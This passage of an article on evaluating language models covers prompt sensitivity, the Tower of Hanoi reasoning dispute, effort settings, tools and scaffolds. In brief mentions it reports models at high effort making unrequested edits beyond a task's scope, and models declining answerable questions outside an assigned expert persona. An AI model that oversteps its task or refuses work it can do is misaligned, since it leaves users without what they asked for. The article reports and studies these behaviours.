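| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows cover only the four open models, so a single swap in the ranking changes the figures a lot. The MATH row is the most useful. Its automatic marker used algebra software to recognise equivalent expressions and was as steady as the judge, so a good parser is apparently enough to get steady results.

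On the multiple-choice tests, though, Hua and colleagues changed both the scoring method and whether the models could write before answering. Likelihood scoring allowed no writing, but a judge needs a written reply, so the models could write freely. On GPQA, the judge was told to ignore any explanation. Part of the added stability may come from the room to reason.

A steady average can also hide changes on individual questions. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The mark stayed the same across templates for 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions, 68% of the MATH questions and only 52% of the GPQA questions. Hua and colleagues read this as high agreement. It also means that on nearly half of the GPQA questions, at least one paraphrase changed whether the answer was right. Random sampling did not cause these changes, since the models always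 chose the most probable next token. The gains and losses mostly cancelled out in the total.

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that small changes to a judge's prompt, such as reordering the items in a marking rubric, also shift the scores it gives. Checking a reply against a known answer is easier than applying a rubric, and replacing Gemini with GPT-4o mini as the judge hardly changed Hua and colleagues' averages on ARC-Challenge.

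The older findings correctly described the published scores, but the newer account better explains the largest swings. When a paraphrase alone moves a score by 30 points, the first thing to check is how the answers were marked. Shifts of a point or two, and changes on individual questions, probably come from the model.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

A public dispute in 2025 involved all of these issues. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models on four puzzles that require keeping track of a changing state. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

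Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles such as Tower of Hanoi and required them to write out every move. A parser extracted the moves from each reply and a simulator ran them. One illegal move failed the attempt. Each model had 25 attempts per puzzle size, and most had an output limit of 64,000 tokens. On Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves), but accuracy fell to near zero at around eight (255 moves). Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, and putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The paper concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

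The most widely shared reply, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was partly a joke. It credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen later said the piece was full of errors and never a serious rebuttal. Marcus dismissed it on those grounds in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Its arguments still need to be judged on their merits, and some are much stronger than others.

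The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs. Apple's original test included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure.

The objection about output length mostly fails. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13, so no model could have completed the 13-disk solution within the limit. But eight disks take only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapses well before the limit. The remaining argument is that models abbreviate even when they have room to continue, as in one reply that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

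In an appendix to a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also reported that solutions typically first went wrong around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten. Running out of space can't explain mistakes that early. In River Crossing, the models were already failing with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves.

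"The Illusion of Thinking" provides weaker evidence that models can't follow a given algorithm. For the Tower of Hanoi, the prompt contained a complete recursive procedure. For Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, it contained a procedure that tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. The second procedure doesn't specify which move to make, so a model that follows it still has to search.

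Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, rather than the full list of moves, which would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen reports very high accuracy over a small number of trials. This result shows that the models could produce the algorithm, which is a standard programming exercise and surely common in their training data, but not that they could carry out hundreds of moves without an error, which is what Apple had tested.

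### What the reruns found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running 10 trials per setting. To rule out output length as the cause of failure, they asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on, often because they moved back and forth between legal positions without making progress.

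With short requests, a model must still make a long run of moves without a mistake. If each request covered five moves, an eight-disk puzzle would take 51 requests, and a model with a 98% chance of getting each one right would solve the puzzle about 36% of the time.

River Crossing gave the opposite result. When tested only on solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably solved those with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. These puzzles are easier than they sound because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 similar-looking crossings. Size alone was a poor guide to difficulty, since the hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

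Other tests also point to real mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with up to eight disks and found that a 30,000-token budget wasn't the main constraint. *BeyondBench* (2025) includes a seven-disk attempt by Qwen3-4B, without its reasoning mode, that failed for reasons other than parsing or token limits. The first 22 moves are right, but the model then puts disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3, keeps making illegal moves, and reports at move 63 of 127 that it has finished.

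### Why small errors look like a collapse

Even when a model really does fail a problem, the cause may not be poor reasoning. The Alignment Forum essay *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* criticises the Apple paper for overlooking mundane explanations, the most obvious being that small errors add up over a long solution.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, made this precise. They suppose that a model's attention, the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use, is always slightly off. On repetitive tasks these inaccuracies tend to point the same way, so the total error grows in proportion to the length c of the task, and the output goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. The formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a count q of the directions in which errors can go. For q = 2, accuracy comes to

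a = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²))

Take the number of Hanoi moves as the length and set r so that accuracy is 50% at seven disks. The last column instead gives every move the same chance of error, as in the earlier estimate for ball swaps:

| Disks | Moves | Accumulating error | Constant error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 100% | 84% |
| 6 | 63 | 94% | 71% |
| 7 | 127 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 255 | 16% | 25% |
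| 9 | 511 | 4% | 6% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% | 0.4% |

The drop at seven disks looks sudden because each added disk doubles the length of the task, but the formula itself doesn't change there. The version that assumes a constant error rate fits Apple's results badly. A first mistake around move 45 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move, and at that rate Claude would have failed about half of the five-disk puzzles, when it nearly always solved them.

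Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It mostly fitted well but failed completely in one case. The fit shows that accuracy can fall this way without any sudden loss of ability. It doesn't prove the mechanism, because Raju and Netrapalli adjusted both of the formula's parameters for each model and prompt, and a version in which errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well.

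That is a problem for the newest study in the dispute, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. The researchers found abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50%, and took them as a sign of brittle pattern matching, on the assumption that real algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually. But they also give the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi as p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where p is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of disks, and note that this leads to a sharp collapse. A model that followed the algorithm but had a small error rate on each move would therefore produce the same curve.

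Enough software around the model can keep errors from accumulating. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes MAKER, a scaffold that completed over a million moves of the Tower of Hanoi, about the number 20 disks require, without an error.

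## Models trained to reason before they answer

Developers can improve a model's results by building software around it. Since about 2024, they have also trained models to reason in steps without being told to.

### From the prompt into the model

The change shows up in the length of replies. In *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls*, McGinness and Baumgartner (2025) counted the tokens in models' replies to true-or-false logic questions. In December 2023, GPT-4 averaged 1.8 tokens, usually just "True" or "False". In August 2024, GPT-4o wrote about 300 tokens in reply to the same kind of prompt.

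Ordinary chat models came to write out steps by default partly because developers trained them on solutions that included the steps. For reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024, developers also use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes many chains of thought, and training makes the ones that ended in right answers more likely, so nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to copy. Training can also strengthen habits that often lead to the right answer, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach, which the prompt "Let's think step by step" doesn't mention.

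A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers a zero-shot prompt, and the service often hides them. "Zero-shot" therefore no longer implies "without reasoning". The difference between such a model's zero-shot score and one from 2022 may reflect different amounts of reasoning as well as different models.

An instruction to answer directly may now shorten the visible reply without stopping the reasoning behind it. Some services don't let users turn the reasoning off. According to Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting*, requests to turn it off in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 return an error. Testers can't measure how accurately such a model answers without reasoning first.

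### The claim that reasoning had stalled

McGinness and Baumgartner drew a much stronger conclusion from their token counts, attributing almost all the improvement in reasoning since GPT-4 to hidden system prompts (instructions that a service adds before the user's text) and to training that made models write a chain of thought by default.

Their questions came from PRONTOQA, a program that generates small deduction puzzles. They used its hardest setting, in which the premises contradict everyday knowledge and some are irrelevant. A question of this kind might be:

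> Every cat is a reptile. Every reptile is a plant. Every horse is blue. Tom is a cat. True or false: Tom is a plant.

The answer is true, and it takes two deductions. Each model answered about 300 questions per prompt, which needed one, two or three deductions. Some prompts also taught a strategy from automated theorem provers, such as working forward from the facts or backward from the question. These are the accuracies, with the average length of the reply in brackets:

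| Prompt | GPT-4 (December 2023) | GPT-4o (August 2024) | Claude 3 Opus (August 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (August 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83% (2 tokens) | 93% (300) | 83% (316) | 73% (88) |
| Step by step | 75% (123) | 93% (430) | 84% (412) | 86% (271) |
| Step by step, with a solved example | 94% (92) | 93% (397) | 85% (255) | 92% (206) |
| Best of three taught strategies | 99% | 95% | 97% | 98% |

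GPT-4o's result fits the explanation well, because it did about as well with only the question as GPT-4 did with a solved example and written steps. Claude 3 Opus's result doesn't fit, because it wrote 316 tokens but scored the same as GPT-4 did when it wrote one word. The token counts also can't distinguish between the two proposed causes, since they show that a model wrote out steps but not why it did so.

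A bigger problem is that the test left almost no room for improvement. GPT-4 already scored between 94% and 99% with four of the six prompts, so a much better model would have scored about the same. The plateau therefore doesn't show that reasoning had stalled.

None of the models was a reasoning model. McGinness and Baumgartner mention o1 in a footnote and take its hidden chain of thought as a further sign that future gains would come from prompt engineering. Later results count against that prediction. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 at the "high" reasoning setting, while its predecessor, Opus 4.8, scored 1.5% at the same setting. Both models already reasoned before answering, so a built-in chain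 of thought can't by itself explain the difference. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for GPT-6 Astra.

Opus 5 also solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, whereas the hardest questions in the logic study took three deductions.

### What a step-by-step request still adds

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured how much telling models to think step by step still improved accuracy in June 2025. They tested five ordinary models and three reasoning models on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each model every question 25 times per prompt. One prompt asked for the answer without any explanation or thinking, another said "Think step by step," and a third added no instruction and let the model reply in any form.

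Each model answered each question 25 times, and the same replies were scored both by average accuracy and by the share of questions the model got right in at least 51%, at least 90% or all of its attempts.

For ordinary models, the step-by-step prompt generally gave higher average accuracy than direct answering. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 13.5 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 11.7, but GPT-4o mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. Replies took 35 to 600% longer. On the strictest measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points, GPT-4o showed no significant change, and the other three models got worse, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, which lost 17.2 points.

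The average can rise while the strict score falls because 25 right answers in a row is a very demanding standard. Suppose a model always gets an easy question right when it answers directly, but writes a faulty chain of thought 2% of the time. Its average on that question falls by only 2 points, yet its chance of getting all 25 attempts right is

0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.60

Reasoning might raise a model's accuracy on a hard question from 20% to 60%. This raises the average a lot but barely changes the strict score. The average better indicates whether a model can solve such problems, while the strict score matters to someone who needs the model to solve them every time.

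When the prompt didn't restrict how the ordinary models replied, many of them wrote out some reasoning anyway, and asking for it made little difference. Much of the apparent benefit of "Think step by step" therefore came from comparing it with prompts that told the models to answer immediately, which lowered their accuracy.

The reasoning models' average accuracy changed very little. It rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, or about six questions out of 198 for each, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost 13.1 points on the all-25 measure. The instruction made replies take 20 to 80% longer, typically an extra 10 to 20 seconds. These models could already reason before replying under the direct prompt, so the instruction mostly added more reasoning of the same kind.

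These results come from one multiple-choice test and from models that have since been replaced. Repeating the work on GPQA Diamond today would tell us little. *Section 6*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card from April 2026, lists scores of 91.3% to 94.5% for the leading models, so no prompt could add more than about 9 points.

### The settings that replaced the prompt

With a current model, the tester directly sets things that used to depend on the wording of the prompt. Some services let the tester turn reasoning on or off. An effort level influences how many tokens the model uses before it answers, and a token budget caps the total. The tester also decides which tools the model can use and how many attempts it gets.

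Recent Claude models have five effort levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The names don't mean the same thing from one model to the next. AI Productivity's *Opus 4.8's "Low" Effort Now Outscores the Old "Max" on Coding Benchmarks* gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

A high effort setting can also make a model reach its output limit before it finishes an answer. For the Mathematical Olympiad, Anthropic ran Opus 5 at max effort with an output limit of 256,000 tokens. When an attempt hit the limit, Anthropic reran it at a lower effort level, which was necessary for one solution. Without the rerun, the model would have failed to deliver a proof it was able to write.

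As a rule of thumb, Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises programmers to raise the effort level if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests. It recommends switching to a more capable model if the first one had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

### How much the effort level changes a score

The July card reports Opus 5's results at several effort levels on FrontierBench, a set of 74 science and engineering tasks done through a command line, and on AutomationBench, which simulates office workflows. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, also reports results at several effort levels on CursorBench, a programming test.

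Other outlets fill in more of the range. All Things How lists scores for the older Opus 4.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that are hard even for specialists. The Decoder reports a test of Opus 5 by the evaluation company Vals.ai on Vibe Code Bench, another programming benchmark. Natural 20 gives results for Claude Mythos 5 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All scores are percentages:

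| Benchmark | Model | Low | Medium | High | Xhigh | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 48.4 | 53.2 | 55.4 | 54.7 |
| FrontierBench | Opus 5 | 25 | – | 39 | 44.4 | 43 |
| Vibe Code Bench | Opus 5 | 76.7 | 82.0 | 89.8 | 88.3 | 88.4 |
| AutomationBench | Opus 5 | – | 24 | – | – | 26.0 |
| CursorBench | Fable 5.1 | – | 68.0 | – | – | 73.4 |
| USAMO 2026 | Mythos 5 | – | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.8 | – |

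The spread across effort settings is 12 points on Humanity's Last Exam and 19 on FrontierBench. In the Wharton tests, asking reasoning models to think step by step changed their average accuracy by only about 3 points. The spread disappears on the olympiad, where medium effort already produced a nearly perfect score. Most of the gain tends to come at the lower effort settings, as on AutomationBench, where medium effort got within 2 points of the maximum.

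The effort setting can also change which model ranks higher. On FrontierBench, Anthropic measured 37.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.7% for Claude Fable 5, both at max effort. Against those scores, Opus 5 would rank last of the three at low effort and first at high effort. The Fable 5 score partly measures Opus 4.8, because safety filters flagged 42% of Fable 5's calls and passed them to that model.

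### When more effort lowers a score

Scores in three rows of the table fall slightly at the highest effort levels. On Humanity's Last Exam, the score drops 0.7 points from xhigh to max, which is less than each score's standard error of about 1 point. Anthropic attributes the FrontierBench drop to noise as well. The Vibe Code Bench drop is only 1.4 points, so it is weak evidence of harm, although the higher levels clearly didn't improve the score.

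Opus 5's score on FrontierCode, a set of 150 programming tasks from open-source projects, did decline above medium effort. Solutions are graded on whether the new code works and whether it keeps to what the task asked for. At medium effort, Opus 5 scored 53.4% on the main set. At the highest effort levels, it tended to make extra improvements to the code, which the grader penalised. When Anthropic added a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task, performance recovered on most of the affected tasks.

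Fable 5.1 had the same problem. Its overall score peaked at 50.9% at medium effort, while its pass rate on the criteria for correct code kept rising with effort. The older Fable 5 made fewer unrequested changes and reached 53.5% at xhigh effort, so the benchmark ranks it above its successor. It is fair to mark down unwanted edits in code that someone has to merge into a project, but the falling score is misleading as a measure of whether the model can fix the bug.

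Higher effort can also make answer extraction fail. On DRACO, a test of long research reports, earlier Claude models were supposed to put tags around the final report. At high effort they occasionally left the tags out, so complete reports were scored as empty. Having the model save its report to a file fixed this.

A higher effort level can lower a score, but where the cause is known, the model was doing too much or presenting its work in the wrong form. There is little evidence here that longer reasoning makes current models worse at finding the right answer. More often, the extra reasoning is wasted. In small experiments with Fable 5, Product Compass found that every effort level solved the same problems by the same method, and that the extra time went into rechecking and caveats.

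### Tools, attempts and teams

Tools can matter far more than effort. Anthropic gives these scores, in percent, with both models at max effort on the first and last benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Opus 5, no tools | Opus 5, tools | Fable 5.1, no tools | Fable 5.1, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chartography (reading specialised charts) | 29.6 | 83.0 | 42.6 | 86.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 56.6 | 63.6 | 60.9 | 65.0 |
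| GDP.pdf (questions on professional documents) | 83.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 85.1 |

For the charts, the tools let a model crop the image and run code on it. Without them, Opus 5 appears unable to read most of the charts, which badly understates what it can do in ordinary use. On the documents, tools made almost no difference. Models can also need tools less as they improve, much as they came to need step-by-step prompts less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that this newer model scored 73.4% on Chartography without tools.

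Measured accuracy also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Opus 5 tried each of the 108 office and data tasks in Toolathlon three times. It succeeded in 80.6% of attempts, solved 87.0% of tasks at least once and solved 73.1% all three times. If every task had the same 80.6% chance of success, the model would be expected to solve about 99% of tasks at least once and 52% all three times. The model evidently solves most tasks reliably and consistently fails a small group, so more attempts at the same settings would add less than the average success rate suggests.

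Using several agents still improves accuracy only modestly. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, a team of ten copies of Opus 5 scored 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent. The team's main advantage was speed. Anthropic estimates that it was nearly six times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. Adding agents also raised the cost, so the comparison can't show how much exchanging messages helped.

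A single agent can also gain from a larger token budget. In ProgramBench, a model rebuilds existing software without seeing its source code. Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden checks after one session and 93% after five. Each session had a new budget of up to a million tokens, and each later session continued from the one before.

Safeguards are another setting that can affect measured accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same network, but Fable has stricter filters for areas such as cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured 55.8% for Fable and 60.9% for Mythos. The gap is only about twice its standard error, but filters that interrupt a task or hand it to a weaker model would probably lower the score.

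### Which prompt choices still matter

Telling a model that it is an expert, another popular piece of prompting advice, has done no better than asking it to reason step by step. In the fourth report of their series, Meincke and colleagues tested six models on about 500 graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy over a prompt without one. Matching the role to the subject, such as a physics expert for physics questions, made little difference.

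Telling models to answer like a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. Models given a mismatched expert role sometimes declined to answer because the question lay outside their assigned expertise, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. If 11 attempts end that way, measured accuracy on the question can't exceed 56%, even if the model is able to answer it correctly.

General encouragement, such as assigning an expert role or asking the model to think step by step, now does little to help current reasoning models. Worked examples also help less than they used to, at least in mathematics. Prompts still help when they give the model information it can't supply for itself, such as how far its changes may go or what form the answer should take. Instructions that discourage reasoning can still lower accuracy a lot, especially in models without built-in reasoning. Once the task and the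 answer format are clear, a tester who suspects that a score is too low will usually learn more by raising the effort level or adding tools than by rewording the question again.

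## How far a single fixed prompt understates a model

How far a reported score understates a model depends on which changes to the setup the tester is willing to allow.

### The elicitation gap as a formula

Write e for a complete setup, meaning everything that goes into a score besides the model M, including any scaffold. Let e₀ be the setup behind the reported score, and let E be the set of allowed setups, including e₀. The elicitation gap is then

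gap(M, e₀, E) = max A(M, e) − A(M, e₀)

where the maximum runs over every e in E. Here A means accuracy over an unlimited supply of questions of the same kind, so luck plays no part in it. The setups may extract answers differently, but they all have to agree on which answers are right.

The gap between a model's score with a fixed prompt and its best score depends on the prompt e₀ and the set of allowed methods E, as well as on the model. On the object-tracking puzzles in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, GPT-4o's score doubled when it used Python instead of reasoning in words. If e₀ asks it to reason in words, the gap is at least 29.5 points when E allows code, but could be zero when it doesn't.

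The resources a setup requires matter for the same reason. Let E(c) contain only the setups that require at most c, measured in money, tokens or the tester's working hours. Raising c can only add setups, so the gap never shrinks. A claim that the gap is 10 points is incomplete unless it also states the resources needed to close it.

Testers can't try every setup in E, so the best one they find will usually be worse than the true best, but luck can also make the measured score of the one they find too high.

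### Five prompting methods on HELM

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a public suite of benchmarks whose leaderboards typically give every model the same fixed prompt. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested what that costs the models. They used six models and seven benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the broad MMLU exam), GPQA, GSM8K and four medical tests. HELM's own code marked all the answers. The five methods were:

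- HELM's prompt, which has no examples and doesn't ask for reasoning.
- Template only, which puts the same instruction into the standard layout of DSPy, a software library for building prompts.
- Step by step, which adds a request for reasoning to that template.
- BFRS, an optimiser that runs the model on training questions and collects its successful solutions as worked examples. It then tries 16 random selections of up to three examples and keeps the best.
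- MIPROv2, an optimiser that also gets a language model to draft new instructions, and searches for the best combination of instruction and examples.

These are the average scores over the seven benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | HELM's prompt | Template only | Step by step | BFRS | MIPROv2 | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8 | 65.1 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4 | 61.7 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 4.8 |
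| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 59.7 | 65.7 | 65.9 | 65.3 | 4.9 |
| o3 Mini | 70.9 | 73.2 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.1 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2 | 59.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 62.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8 | 49.3 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

The best prompt raised scores by 6 points on average. Qwen3 4B, by far the smallest model, gained 12.6 points, and o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3.

Most of the gain came from letting the models reason. Averaged over the six models, accuracy was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the template and 66.2% with the step-by-step prompt. The two optimisers together averaged 66.3%, only a tenth of a point more. They also added more than 1,700 tokens to each question, while the step-by-step prompt added 164.

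A smaller comparison kept the instructions and examples fixed and changed only whether the model reasoned. On MedCalc-Bench, which tests medical calculations from patient notes, Qwen3 4B averaged 8.7% over three prompts without reasoning and 21.7% over the matching three with it. The standard deviation across prompts also fell from 3.5 points to 1.0. There were only six prompts, but the result suggests that wording matters less when the model can write out its work.

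The pattern does not hold for o3 Mini, whose whole gain came from the template. Its score rose from 57.6% to 66.6% on GPQA and from 88.6% to 93.6% on GSM8K, and barely changed on the other benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B also gained 15 points on GPQA from the template alone, and the request for reasoning then added nothing. Since the instruction was the same, the most likely explanation is that the new layout led to answers in a form that HELM's code could read. But the new layout lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on GSM8K by almost 7 points.

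The optimisers may have added so little because they had too few questions for comparing prompts. They used at most 100 validation questions. With 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so a prompt that was truly 2 points better would often have scored lower. For MMLU-Pro they had only 35 questions, and the prompt MIPROv2 selected gave Llama 3.3 70B a score of 56.5%, 12 points below its score with the plain step-by-step prompt. Optimisation did help on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, where Qwen3 4B scored 75.3% with the step-by-step prompt and 78.8% with MIPROv2.

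None of these models is current, and the results are a poor guide to the gap for today's leading models because those models reason without being asked to. The figure for o3 Mini is probably the closest guide. The study capped replies at under 200 tokens, so even the best scores in the table may understate what the six models could do.

### Reversed rankings

Under each model's best prompt, the order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Here are three of the reversals, with scores in percent:

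| Benchmark | Models | HELM's prompt | Best prompt for each | Step by step for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 78.4 / 80.6 | 76.2 / 79.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench | o3 Mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.7 / 35.3 | 34.2 / 35.3 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 84.2 / 90.7 | 83.1 / 90.7 |

Each MMLU-Pro score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so neither ranking of o3 Mini and Claude is certain. The MedCalc-Bench result is more informative. With HELM's prompt, o3 Mini appeared to be 13 points better at medical calculations, but that lead disappeared when Claude could reason too, leaving Claude ahead by a negligible amount. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's new lead is too large to be noise.

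Qwen3 4B came last on all seven benchmarks with HELM's prompt. With the best prompts, it narrowly outscored Llama 3.3 70B, a model about 18 times its size, on three of them. Two of those leads were 0.2 points or less, so it is safer to call those two results ties.

Better prompts don't always bring models closer together. On GPQA, o3 Mini's lead over Claude grew from 0.6 to 4.3 points.

### Better scaffolds on agent tasks

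When a model works as an agent, with tools and many steps, E also includes every scaffold that someone could build around it. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, tried a series of scaffolds on 195 tasks, from fixing servers to answering science questions with web access. With the simplest scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks before OpenAI's further training and 30% after it. Adding more tools and a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at every step raised the further-trained version's success rate to 38%. The 30% and 38% figures have intervals of about 6 points either way, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

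The scaffold work therefore improved performance much less than OpenAI's training did. But two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a careless scaffold can apparently reduce accuracy more easily than a careful one can increase it.

A year later, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reported a far larger effect. Models had to rewrite small programs for graphics processors so that they ran faster. In the original benchmark results, the best output from several models made the programs 1.05 times as fast on average. With a new scaffold, three of the same models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) together reached 1.81 times. The scaffold ran eight attempts in parallel, tested each program and started new attempts from earlier ones, usually for 300 attempts in all.

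The improvement took about four weeks of an engineer's time and up to $35 per task. The original test had spent around $1 per task, and at that budget the models seemed almost useless for this work. The programs were still getting faster after 200 attempts, so even the $35 results understate what the models can do. The higher budget is easy to justify here because METR estimates that the faster programs would be worth far more than they cost to produce.

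### Whether scaffolds still add much

Later evidence conflicts with earlier findings. In February 2026, METR (2026) compared its standard scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. It measured each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. METR then resampled the results at random many times (a bootstrap) to estimate how much they could vary by chance. Claude Code had a longer horizon than the standard scaffold in 50.7% of samples with Opus 4.5, while Codex did in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Neither difference was statistically significant.

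The test conditions may have lowered the scores of Claude Code and Codex. People normally use these products interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR also used the general GPT-5 model instead of the version trained for Codex. A shortage of tokens doesn't seem to explain the result, since giving Opus 4.5 four times as many in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon.

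*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* supports the opposite view. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of work. One scaffold was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the last, the model wrote a plan without tools and then carried it out. The table shows the difference in points between each model's best and worst scaffold. A software fault had broken off many of the Claude runs, so the results for the harder questions appear both without those runs and with them counted as failures:

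| Model | Easier questions, broken runs left out | Harder questions, broken runs left out | Harder questions, broken runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. That held for the Claude models on the easier questions but not on the harder ones, where Opus scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

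The 28 points probably overstate the effect of the scaffold's structure. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had web search and a text editor, so tools may account for much of the difference. Most of the broken runs were also on the two planning scaffolds, and the remaining runs may have been the easier ones. Comparing those two scaffolds with each other is fairer because they had the same tools. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% when it wrote a plan and carried it out, and 75.2% with separate roles. All the models ran with their reasoning mode off, which may have made a written plan more useful than usual.

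A best-minus-worst difference also can't be negative, so it will be above zero even if the scaffolds are equally good. The 4-point difference for GPT-5.5 on the easier questions could easily be noise.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost for 18 models under various scaffolds. After controlling for benchmark and cost per run, they found that the scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the model did. In the most extreme cases, one scaffold reached the same accuracy as another at about a hundredth of the cost. Most scaffolds designed for a particular benchmark raised accuracy, but on GAIA such a scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

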